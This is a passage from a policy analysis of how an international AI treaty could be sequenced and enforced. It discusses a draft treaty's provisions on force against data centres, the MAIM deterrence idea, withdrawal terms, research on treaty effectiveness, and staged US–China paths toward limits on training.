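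The same veto would probably protect either country from a formal finding that it had broken the treaty. Each would still have inspectors at the other's declared sites, and under the draft both would also be expected to run their own intelligence operations. If those operations found evidence of a secret data centre, the treaty's peaceful procedures could still stall, leaving the accuser to act alone.

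### When the draft allows force

Article XII lets a party take what the draft calls Protective Actions if there is "credible evidence" that any state or group is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the limits. These include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres. A party doesn't need the Council's permission, but it must publish its reasons, limit harm to civilians and stop once the threat has ended. Except in an emergency, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. The other parties promise not to treat a proper action as aggression or retaliate against it.

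These powers extend to states that never joined, since the danger would not stop at their borders. The paper argues that stating the threat openly makes it a better deterrent. The written conditions are also meant to restrain states that might otherwise attack on a flimsier pretext.

International law is a serious obstacle. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence or with Security Council authorisation. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments accept that a state may also strike first when an attack is imminent, but far fewer accept this when the danger may be years away. The Security Council, including the United States, voted unanimously to condemn Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor.

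The draft relies on Article 51 even though a training run is not an armed attack and its owner may have no hostile intention. It argues that the speed and scale of the danger may require states to act early. Its historical examples include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These examples show that states take such action but do little to show that it is legal.

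A new treaty could not remove the problem. Parties might consent in advance to some measures on their own territory, though lawyers would argue about how far that consent could go. They could not consent on behalf of a non-party, which would keep its right to defend itself if they attacked it. Article 103 of the UN Charter also places a state's duties under the Charter above its duties under any other treaty.

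The lawful route against an outsider would be a Security Council resolution authorising force. With the United States and China leading the coalition, the risk of a veto would come from Russia, Britain and France. Article XII lists an appeal to the Security Council among the earlier steps but does not require the Council's approval. Requiring it would make the article much easier to defend in law, but would bring delay and a possible veto.

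### Striking the wrong building

Even a lawful strike could hit an innocent target. Let $p$ be the share of suspicious sites that really house a forbidden project, $h$ the chance that intelligence correctly flags such a site, and $f$ the chance that it wrongly flags an innocent one. The probability that a flagged site is guilty is

$$P = \frac{h \times p}{h \times p + f \times (1 - p)}$$

With invented values of 1% for $p$, 90% for $h$ and 5% for $f$, $P$ is about 15%, so more than five out of six flagged sites would be innocent. Inspectors could raise $P$ considerably by visiting a flagged site, but a non-party has no duty to let them in.

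A government must then decide how sure it needs to be. If a real project would do $L$ of damage and a strike would do $K$, a simple comparison of expected losses favours striking whenever $P$, the probability that the project is real, is greater than $K/L$. Someone who thinks superintelligence would kill everyone will set $L$ extremely high, and may be willing to bomb a data centre on a 1% suspicion. The draft's account of the danger therefore works against its requirement that force be a last resort.

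The presumption in Article II makes mistakes even more likely, because it treats a developer who accidentally exceeded the training limit as someone trying to build superintelligence. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons stockpiles that turned out not to exist, despite years of intelligence work on a far more familiar kind of weapon.

Under Article XII, the Council reviews each action afterwards and can penalise a party that acted without good reason. But because the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. An independent panel would be a better judge, though neither government would readily accept one.

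The main difficulty with using force against a great power is retaliation. A missile strike on an American or Chinese data centre would be an attack on a nuclear-armed state, even if both countries had promised not to treat it as provocative. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that states' red lines on AI are unclear, and that a lead of several months might be enough to provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure. Barnett accepts that leaders might be unwilling to threaten force, but argues that a government worried enough to restrain its own AI would probably be worried enough to follow through. His argument is more convincing when the target is a small state outside the treaty with one large data centre than when it is a rival with hundreds of nuclear warheads.

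### Sabotage without a treaty

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage can restrain an AI race without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would disable the project. They could begin with covert sabotage, move to open cyberattacks and finally bomb the data centres. Each state would expect this and hold back, so restraint would not depend on long negotiations or a moratorium that might be unenforceable.

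The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to show why a nuclear power does not strike first. Let $\pi$ be the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate, $D$ the damage from retaliation if it fails, and $I$ the cost of the strike. Striking is worthwhile only if the prize exceeds

$$V^{*} = \frac{I + (1 - \pi) D}{\pi}$$

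If $I$ is 1 and $D$ is 100, a state with a 90% chance of disarming its enemy would need a prize of about 12 to strike. With a 10% chance, it would need a prize of 910. Submarines and hardened silos keep $\pi$ low, so both sides can safely wait. In the paper's model of a race to human-level AI, the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, so waiting is not safe.

That does not refute MAIM, which relies on stopping a project before it succeeds. Retaliation is not its main mechanism, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* explains. But the sabotage has to come in time. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of the other's projects and can sabotage them. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a similar assumption, that rivals can detect dangerous progress and interrupt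 it before anyone builds a system smarter than people.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if better security made AI projects very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, missile strikes would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would be dangerously unstable. Companies have strong reasons to improve security anyway, to keep out thieves and spies.

Critics also object to the threat on principle. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND research institute call it "unilateral and coercive". AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one and that its rivals would be defending themselves. It adds that building superintelligence may come to count as a grave escalation, though few people see it that way now. Unless governments come to share that view, one side's self-defence may look to the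 other like an unprovoked attack.

Because of the two vetoes, the MIRI draft would, like MAIM, rely largely on the threat of sabotage between Washington and Beijing. The draft's advantage is that both governments would know in advance which training runs and chip clusters were forbidden, and inspectors could settle some suspicions before anyone acted on them. But MAIM doesn't require anyone to sign a treaty, which matters as long as neither government will.

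### Leaving, and lifting the limits

The draft has no end date. A party may withdraw on the same grounds as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but must give 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, along with equipment such as advanced chip-making machines. After leaving, it could still face Protective Actions.

This requirement would prevent a repeat of North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty with its nuclear equipment intact. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the requirement goes beyond the precedents they found. For the United States, it would mean giving up nearly all its AI data centres, including those that run permitted models. A great power that had decided to leave would be very unlikely to comply, and one considering whether to join might refuse because of the clause.

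The paper mentions stronger barriers to withdrawal but leaves them out of the draft treaty. The two countries could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing a licence. They could also place important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them. These measures would all make leaving harder, but a government would be nervous about giving a rival an off switch for computers that its own hospitals and banks depend on.

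Finke proposes four months' notice for withdrawal, under an exit clause meant for the case where an outsider catches up. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so a party that gave notice when the outsider started building could resume larger runs in time. But four months is shorter than the notice period in about 72% of the 86 international agreements in one study, and it would leave the remaining parties little time to respond if the United States or China left.

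A treaty could also bar withdrawal for a fixed period. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, bound its parties for about 14 years and required two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice in 1934, and the limits ended in 1936. An AI agreement could hardly bind states for 14 years, but binding them for two or three might reassure them more than a long notice period that a determined state would ignore.

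The two proposals also differ on what happens if the parties cannot agree on the future of the limits. Under the MIRI draft, the limits continue, and either Council member can veto raising them. Under Finke's five-year plan, they lapse unless the parties agree otherwise. A government whose main fear is superintelligence will prefer the MIRI draft's default, while one more afraid of being locked out of a valuable technology will prefer Finke's.

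Neither text contains a finished test for when larger training runs would be safe. The MIRI commentary suggests four conditions: a research field with years of success at making AI follow human intentions, an expert consensus that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single development project under global monitoring. Finke surveyed eight earlier treaty regimes and found that none specified what achievement would end the regime.

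The candidates that Finke considers all have problems:

- **Approval by a council of experts.** Governments might weigh mass unemployment against the risk of extinction differently from the experts, and resent handing over the decision.
- **Resistance to misuse in testing.** In one study, testers spent 3,000 hours on a system and none got harmful output in all ten test cases. After the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.
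- **A period without serious incidents.** Someone who wanted to keep the cap could stage incidents, and a safe record with today's models says little about much stronger ones.
- **A global AI project.** States would have to create an organisation that might become more powerful than any of them, and any state whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

Finke would give most weight to whether a condition tracks the real danger, even if that makes it somewhat harder for the parties to verify. That is sensible in principle, but the parties would be likely to disagree about whether a vague condition had been met, and the treaty's numerical limits are meant to avoid such disputes.

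### What the authors leave unsolved

Scher and colleagues call their thresholds guesses, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to produce a dangerous model. They also admit that their definition of AI may be broad enough to include a spellchecker. They leave precise definitions of AI chips, and many details of the monitoring, to annexes they have not written.

Chips secure enough for remote monitoring by rival governments might take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to stay on site or operators would have to switch off whatever nobody could check. The draft allows lighter inspection of sensitive military sites, but the paper acknowledges that other parties might think this unfair. Taiwan, whose chip factories the treaty would have to cover, could not easily join as a state. The paper suggests copying Taiwan's nuclear energy arrangement, under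 which it accepts international inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Hidden chips are a larger worry. The authors estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If just 1,000 of these stayed hidden, someone could assemble them in one place and complete a prohibited training run in about a month. Destroying all AI chips would give other states far more warning of a secret project, perhaps a decade or more, but it would end the use of today's models. The authors chose to keep the chips and rely on monitoring, but concede that this may be the wrong balance.

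They also do not know how well anyone could monitor the use of models that can do dangerous research, or whether the agreement could still work if someone found a way to build AI with few chips. They think the agreement might have to last for decades, because making superintelligence safe could be very hard and a five-year pause might not be enough.

They accept that neither Washington nor Beijing is worried enough to sign, so they outline a staged path towards adoption. They expect that if the leaders of countries that had signed ever suspected a secret project that inspectors could neither confirm nor rule out, those leaders would have to weigh the risk of letting it continue against the risk of abandoning the treaty and building a superintelligence themselves.

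## What the cases show about the order of provisions

The table compares seven treaties on the seven questions that a basic text tends to leave open. The treaties all named their subject at signature, so the column on updating shows only whether technical terms can change without a new round of ratifications. The column on non-parties shows whether the parties agreed on any special rule for dealing with them.

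| Treaty and year of signature | Who must join | Updating | Checking | Breach | Non-parties | Exit and end | Costs and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited test ban, 1963 | At signature | Never | Never | Never | Never | At signature | Never |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | At signature | Never | At signature in outline; details 1971, 1997 | Never | At signature; tightened 1992, outside the treaty | At signature; duration settled 1995 | At signature |
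| Biological weapons, 1972 | At signature | Never | Never | At signature (complaints only) | Never | At signature | At signature, in general terms |
| Ozone, 1985 | At signature; new condition 1987 | Added 1987 | Added 1987 | Added 1990 | Added 1987 | At signature | Added 1990 |
| Chemical weapons, 1993 | At signature | At signature | At signature | At signature | At signature | At signature | At signature |
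| Complete test ban, 1996 (not in force) | At signature | At signature | At signature | At signature | Never | At signature | At signature |
| Council of Europe AI convention, 2024 (not in force) | At signature | Not so far | At signature (self-reports) | Not so far | At signature (encouragement only) | At signature | At signature |

Every treaty settled at signature who had to ratify and how a party could leave. The treaties have little else in common. The six older ones left 16 gaps, and their parties later filled five, all in the ozone regime. The other 11 are still open, some after more than sixty years. The count is crude, because it treats the lack of a budget in the 1963 ban, which needed none, the same as the lack of inspectors for biological weapons. Even so, it gives little reason to expect that parties will add a missing clause later.

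The ozone and nuclear weapons regimes developed the most after signature, and each had a standing body that could work out further rules. The biological weapons convention created no comparable body.

A treaty can work with many gaps. The 1963 ban has the most, yet its three original parties have kept it for 63 years, partly because other states could detect a breach from abroad. A more complete treaty is not guaranteed to succeed, since the 1996 test ban settled six of the seven questions and has still not entered into force. Only the chemical convention was complete at signature and then took effect, and states concluded it when the two largest holders already wanted fewer chemical weapons. The US–China understandings of 2026 settle little beyond who takes part.

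### Research across many treaties

Seven well-known treaties are a poor sample. In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) gathered 224 studies of treaties' effects and statistically combined the results of 82 of them. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security showed no measurable effect.

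In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a brief for policymakers, Poirier and Hoffman report that the synthesis found enforcement was the only design choice associated with better results outside trade and finance. Enforcement here means measures such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties from smaller negotiating forums tended to do better, perhaps because reaching consensus among many states weakens the text.

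They also found larger effects when researchers measured from signature instead of from ratification or entry into force. This result matters most for the order of provisions because, if governments change course around the time they sign, a clause added ten years later may come too late to influence them. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing a treaty itself shapes how governments behave, but governments may also sign because they have already decided to change.

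The difficulty is one of selection, since states choose which treaties to join. Let $D$ be the difference in behaviour between parties and non-parties, $T$ the part that the treaty causes, and $S$ the part that would have existed anyway:

$$D = T + S$$

Suppose 90% of parties and 60% of non-parties stay below some limit. The treaty appears to raise the share staying below the limit by 30 percentage points. If 85% of the parties would have stayed below the limit without the treaty, its true effect on them is five percentage points.

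Selection can also make a treaty look harmful. Poirier and Hoffman report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with the most harmful effects in the synthesis, including more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments signed it for diplomatic reward and then faced few consequences for ignoring it. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, a study of child mortality and vaccination, notes that some states ratify such treaties only to gain admission to an organisation or avoid criticism. It also cites research by the political scientist Beth Simmons, who used a different method and found a weak beneficial effect on measles vaccination. The treaty's apparent effect can therefore vary with the outcome measured and the method used.

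Political scientists have argued about how to separate the two effects. Jana von Stein argued in 2005 that a treaty may mainly screen states, by attracting those that would have complied anyway. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), Simmons and Hopkins objected that von Stein's method relied on strong assumptions, and found that treaties both screen and constrain.

The finding on enforcement has its own selection problem, because negotiators do not add penalties at random. Penalties will look more useful than they are if negotiators add them mostly where governments already intend to comply, and less useful if they add them where cheating is most tempting. The synthesis also covers only treaties among more than two countries, so it provides no direct evidence on a US–China agreement. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that the lack of a measurable effect may partly reflect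 a lack of good studies. Inspectors watched states destroy 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, an effect that is clear without statistical analysis.

### Confusion or temptation

How early a treaty needs penalties depends on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that governments seldom break them deliberately. They trace most breaches to unclear wording, a lack of capacity, and the time that large social or economic changes take. Four years after the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their use of CFCs. Most of the others were developing countries that could not report fully without technical help.

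A treaty can work like a speed limit, which is effective enough even though many drivers go slightly over it. Security treaties can survive serious breaches too. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, although a 1972 treaty on missile defence allowed such radars only on the edge of the country. The United States protested for years but never seriously pursued withdrawal, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar.

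On this view, an AI treaty needs clear definitions and technical help more than penalties. But Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can verify their starting assumption, that states tend to comply. They also examine only treaties that states were willing to sign.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) reply in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that states choose treaties they can keep without much effort, so high compliance reveals little about how they would behave under a demanding one. They illustrate this with a school board member who finds that an orchestra with 75% fewer rehearsals makes no more mistakes than a rival, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, when the orchestra may have switched to easier music. They call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it.

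A simplified version of their argument shows why deep treaties need larger penalties. Suppose a party gains $g$ by cheating once and then loses $\ell$ in each of the next $k$ periods, because the others stop cooperating. If it values each period at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, cheating does not pay as long as

$$g \leq \ell \left( \delta + \delta^2 + \dots + \delta^k \right)$$

When $\delta$ is 0.95, two periods of punishment deter cheating worth up to about 1.9 times $\ell$, and permanent punishment deters cheating worth up to 19 times $\ell$. In the tariff treaty that Downs and colleagues model, two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a 5% cut in tariffs, but even permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

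In a race to build frontier AI, the discount factor $\delta$ could be much lower. A government that expects one training run to settle the contest will care little about trade it might lose ten years later. If $\delta$ is 0.5, even permanent punishment deters cheating only when the gain is no more than one period's loss from the punishment. Penalties imposed after a run would then achieve little, and catching the run before it finished would matter more.

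The history of trade agreements gives some support for adding penalties as a treaty deepens. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which preceded the WTO, a state could block a ruling against itself, and members authorised sanctions only once. When governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and retaliation automatic unless every member objected. That system has since stalled, but it worked for many years under commitments much more demanding than the early ones.

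Selection limits this evidence too, because Downs and colleagues chose their cases as counterexamples and say these are not typical. They called the Montreal Protocol shallow before developing countries had to begin their cuts. They also accept that some late Cold War nuclear agreements made deep cuts without penalties, although they attribute much of this to the collapse of the Soviet system.

The two accounts are useful for different clauses of an AI treaty. A duty to report incidents would require little of a government, so most failures would probably come from vague wording or weak regulators. The warning about temptation matters more for a cap on training, which would be among the deepest commitments any treaty has contained.

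### Four possible sequences

Governments could begin with principles and an institution, as they did for the ozone layer. This approach attracts many states because it requires little of them, and it gives them a forum for acting when new evidence emerges or a shock occurs. Trager, writing in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December 2026, sees little hope for now that the United States and China will agree a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. As a realistic short-term option, Trager proposes a new international body to set AI standards, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance.

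The weakness is that the binding part can take many years. States adopted a framework convention on tobacco in 2003, but its protocol on illicit trade followed in 2012 and took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Cyber security is a worse precedent. UN experts first met on it in 2004 and produced 11 voluntary norms in 2015, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. The permanent UN mechanism that now continues their work is still non-binding.

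A different approach is to start with research and tests on verification. Shih and colleagues argue that verification could widen the scope for US–China cooperation by making each country more confident that the other is keeping its commitments. Neither government would have to give up anything to begin, and the results would be useful whatever the treaty said. Negotiators could also use the work to avoid spending months drafting promises they can't check.

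But research can always continue, and a government that dislikes limits can keep asking for more tests of the new instruments. Meanwhile, developers would remain free to build larger systems, perhaps with methods that the instruments could not detect. Scientific agreement also doesn't necessarily bring political agreement. Experts concluded in 1958 that a network of stations could verify a complete nuclear test ban, but states did not sign one until 1996.

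Governments could instead begin with one narrow duty that they already know how to check. Oil tankers are a good example. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, where enforcement was difficult, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, which inspectors could check in port. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the tanks took up cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, at a cost of about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues use this case to show the value of penalties, but it also mattered that governments chose a duty inspectors could check.

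For AI, the equivalent might be a duty to declare chips or large training runs. Such a duty could start quickly, as the 1963 test ban did after ten days of negotiation. But the activity might move to wherever the duty does not apply, as nuclear testing moved underground, and the public might lose interest once governments have signed an agreement.

The last sequence would impose limits immediately and settle the other terms later. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) argues for slowing down first, to allow time to build verification, independent assessment of dangerous abilities and joint monitoring of incidents. Binding rules and an enforcement body would follow. Delay in agreeing the remaining terms would then do less harm, because the systems they were meant to govern would be advancing more slowly.

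*Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, published in Mint by members of an interdisciplinary research group, proposes a more concrete version, a "hardwired pause" that would stop factories from making chips that can train frontier models. Factories could still make chips that run approved models but are impractical for training new ones. The article suggests the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. It would rely on suppliers that are easy to find and on equipment too bulky to hide easily. Each of ASML's most advanced machines takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes to ship.

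Immediate limits require states to make their largest concession when trust is lowest and verification tools are least ready. The disputes over the 1974 cap on underground nuclear tests show the danger of this. The hardwired pause would avoid some of these problems by restricting chip factories, but existing training chips would stay in use until enough new ones replaced them, and somebody would have to monitor them until then. Washington's present policy also favours, instead of limits, voluntary pledges by AI companies that President Trump calls "morally binding".

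### A staged path to a ban

Scher and colleagues combine these approaches in an appendix to their draft treaty against superintelligence. They call it a hypothetical scenario and do not recommend it. It has six stages:

1. **Foundations.** The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration. They rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids, hospitals and election systems. Both countries begin tracking chips and AI research, make limited declarations about them, and start research on verification.
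2. **Transparency.** Senior officials get secure lines to one another. Each year the two governments confidentially describe their most consequential AI systems, including the purpose and abilities of each, the hardware it uses, and the location and capacity of data centres. They do not share model weights or algorithms. They notify each other before major training runs and deployments, and other states begin voluntary disclosures.
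3. **Commitments and tests.** The two governments lead negotiations on a ban on training above $10^{24}$ FLOP, on moving chips to monitored sites and on limits to research. They test ways of checking how operators use chips.
4. **The full agreement.** The draft treaty takes effect.
5. **Preparation.** States use the time to work on making superintelligence safe, preventing misuse, managing economic and political disruption, and avoiding concentrations of power.
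6. **Superintelligence.** States put the solutions into practice and keep the safeguards in place.

The first two stages would be valuable even if the later ones were never reached. Notice of training runs would make each government less likely to mistake the other's project for preparations for an attack, and the early declarations would give later inspectors a baseline for their findings. The United States and China have already taken a few of these steps. Their agreed channel for AI incidents resembles part of the second stage, although they have not promised to notify each other of training runs.

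The path also has an obvious stopping place before the third stage, when governments would move from mostly talking and disclosing to negotiating over what to give up. The appendix contains no dates and no event that would move states from one stage to the next. It also fits poorly with the main paper's warning that delay makes several developments more likely, including the spread of hardware, that could make reliable monitoring infeasible.

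### What thirty months would mean

States signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, 30 months later. That was fast for a treaty, and the chemistry of the ozone layer hardly changed in the meantime, but AI changes more over a period that long.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by "time horizon", the length of a task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for $m$ months, they would grow by a factor of

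$$G = 2^{m/3.6}$$

The table applies this to several treaties, with a second column for doubling at half the speed.

| Interval | Months | Growth, doubling every 3.6 months | Growth, doubling every 7.2 months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1963 test ban, signature to entry into force | 2 | 1.5-fold | 1.2-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, signature to entry into force | 20 | 47-fold | 7-fold |
| Council of Europe AI convention, signature to December 2026 | 27 | 181-fold | 13-fold |
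| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 30 | 323-fold | 18-fold |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, signature to entry into force | 51 | 18,000-fold | 136-fold |

Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Growth of about 300-fold would raise this to more than 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The largest figures are not reliable forecasts, because the trend in software tasks may slow, and the trend does not measure danger directly. Even at half the speed, models would change far more in 30 months than refrigerants did. If the first three stages of the Scher path took a year each, time horizons would grow about a thousandfold at METR's rate before the full agreement began.

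A treaty that starts with principles alone fares worst in the comparison. Even if it repeated the ozone success, its first limits would arrive in a very different world. Starting with verification research does somewhat better, because more capable AI might speed up the design and testing of instruments, though it might equally help developers evade them. A narrow duty can start soon but needs frequent updating. Immediate limits deal best with the passage of time if states accept them, but years of failed negotiation over a limit would leave governments with less than a quick agreement on declarations could have given them.

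The most defensible plan is therefore to start with a duty that inspectors can already check, begin testing at the same time, and set dates in the treaty for negotiating limits. If the United States and China became willing to accept a cap now, they should adopt it without waiting.

### Clauses that are hard to add later

The amendment rule has to be right from the start because any later change to it must follow that same rule. Chayes and Chayes point out that amendments and protocols usually need the same ratification as the original treaty, so a dissatisfied party can block or avoid them. Scher and colleagues note that states have never amended the Non-Proliferation Treaty or the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention will have the same problem, since one party can block an amendment.

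A first AI treaty also needs someone with the power to update its definitions. Besides the ozone and chemical treaties, the International Monetary Fund and civil aviation offer good precedents. The fund's founding agreement lets its governing bodies interpret the text, and in 1952 they used that power to settle whether the fund could attach economic conditions to its lending. In civil aviation, states can adopt technical rules by vote, and the rules bind every state that doesn't opt out. An opt-out would be dangerous in a cap on AI training, since the state most likely to use it would be a leading developer.

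Chayes and Chayes warn that detail in a treaty creates loopholes and then needs constant revision, so very detailed definitions may not remove the need for a body that can update them. They contrast the 1963 test ban, which fills two or three pages, with a later US–Soviet treaty on nuclear arsenals that is the size of a telephone book. Creating an updating body after signature would be much harder, because by then states would know which of them it was likely to restrict.

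A treaty's entry-into-force condition applies before the treaty has any institution that could fix it. Supporters of the 1996 test ban have held repeated conferences but have been unable to waive its condition. Copying the ozone protocol's condition would not work for AI either. The Korea Times puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the EU's at about 5%. If a treaty required ratification by states with two thirds of that capacity, the United States could meet the condition alone. Only a threshold above 85% would also require China, and even that would stop working if the shares shifted. Once both governments have agreed on the text, it is simpler for the condition to name only the United States and China.

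Rules on non-parties become harder to agree once companies have customers to lose. Nuclear suppliers tightened their terms too late to stop Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons, whereas the ozone parties announced their trade restrictions in 1987, before most states had decided whether to join. An AI coalition has a further reason to set these rules early, because it cannot easily recover chips after selling them.

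The case for acting early is clearest for record-keeping. A government that agrees to inspections in 2029 cannot go back and log the chips its companies bought or the training runs they carried out in 2027. Inspectors in Iraq could use old import records to expose a biological weapons programme only because somebody had kept them. The first treaty could require chip makers, cloud providers and developers to preserve records of sales, transfers and large training runs, and to lodge hashes of those records so that later changes could be detected. They would not have to show the records to a foreign government until states had agreed on access. This duty is small enough to include even in a treaty that starts with principles.

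Exit rules also belong in the first text, as drafters have always recognised. Leaving them out would not reliably keep states in. Finke notes that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties can allow a state to leave after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and suggests that a state outside the treaty catching up in AI could count as such a change. But parties that had discussed this danger during the negotiations would struggle to argue that it was unforeseen, so trying to leave on this ground would probably cause a legal dispute during a crisis.

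### What can wait, and the case against waiting

The details of inspection can come later if the first text establishes the right to inspect and extends it to undeclared sites. The number of visits, the choice of sensors and the rules for protecting secrets depend on tests that engineers have barely begun. The IAEA wrote its model agreement three years after states signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But a deadline for accepting inspection rules needs a penalty for missing it, as North Korea's late safeguards agreement showed. An AI treaty could suspend a late state's right to buy chips from other parties until it accepted the rules.

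Graded penalties can also be agreed later. The ozone parties agreed on theirs before the first major deadlines, and the chemical weapons parties voted in 2018 to let inspectors identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. Guzman observes that states often choose to leave dispute settlement or monitoring out of an agreement. Koremenos (2014) finds that an agreement without formal inducements to comply can still be meaningful, because states sometimes rely on informal ones. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* similarly treats enforcement as a whole strategy for shaping what leaders expect to happen after a breach, of which punishment is only one part.

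The evidence on enforcement is the best argument against this division. Hoffman and colleagues found that enforcement was the only design choice associated with success in treaties outside trade and finance. A government that intends to cheat has a strong reason to join a treaty without penalties and then oppose adding them. If the parties decide by consensus, it can block penalties indefinitely. Fred Iklé, who later defended the biological weapons convention before the Senate, asked in a 1961 article what would happen after a violation was detected. A treaty that postpones that decision may deter nobody in its first years, which could be the most important ones for AI.

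The objection is strong enough that the first treaty should include at least one automatic penalty, even a crude one. The simplest is to treat a party in serious breach as a non-party, so that it loses access to chips and shared computing until it complies. The accused state should have no vote on whether a breach has occurred. Lawyers could then work out warnings, partial suspensions and appeals over the following years.

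This would be a credible threat to most states, but much less so to the United States, whose companies design most AI chips, or to China as its own chip industry grows. Each would mainly fear that the other would resume large training runs. That threat deters only if the other side learns of the breach in time to respond, so a treaty between them would need rapid notice and early checks more urgently than a detailed scale of penalties.
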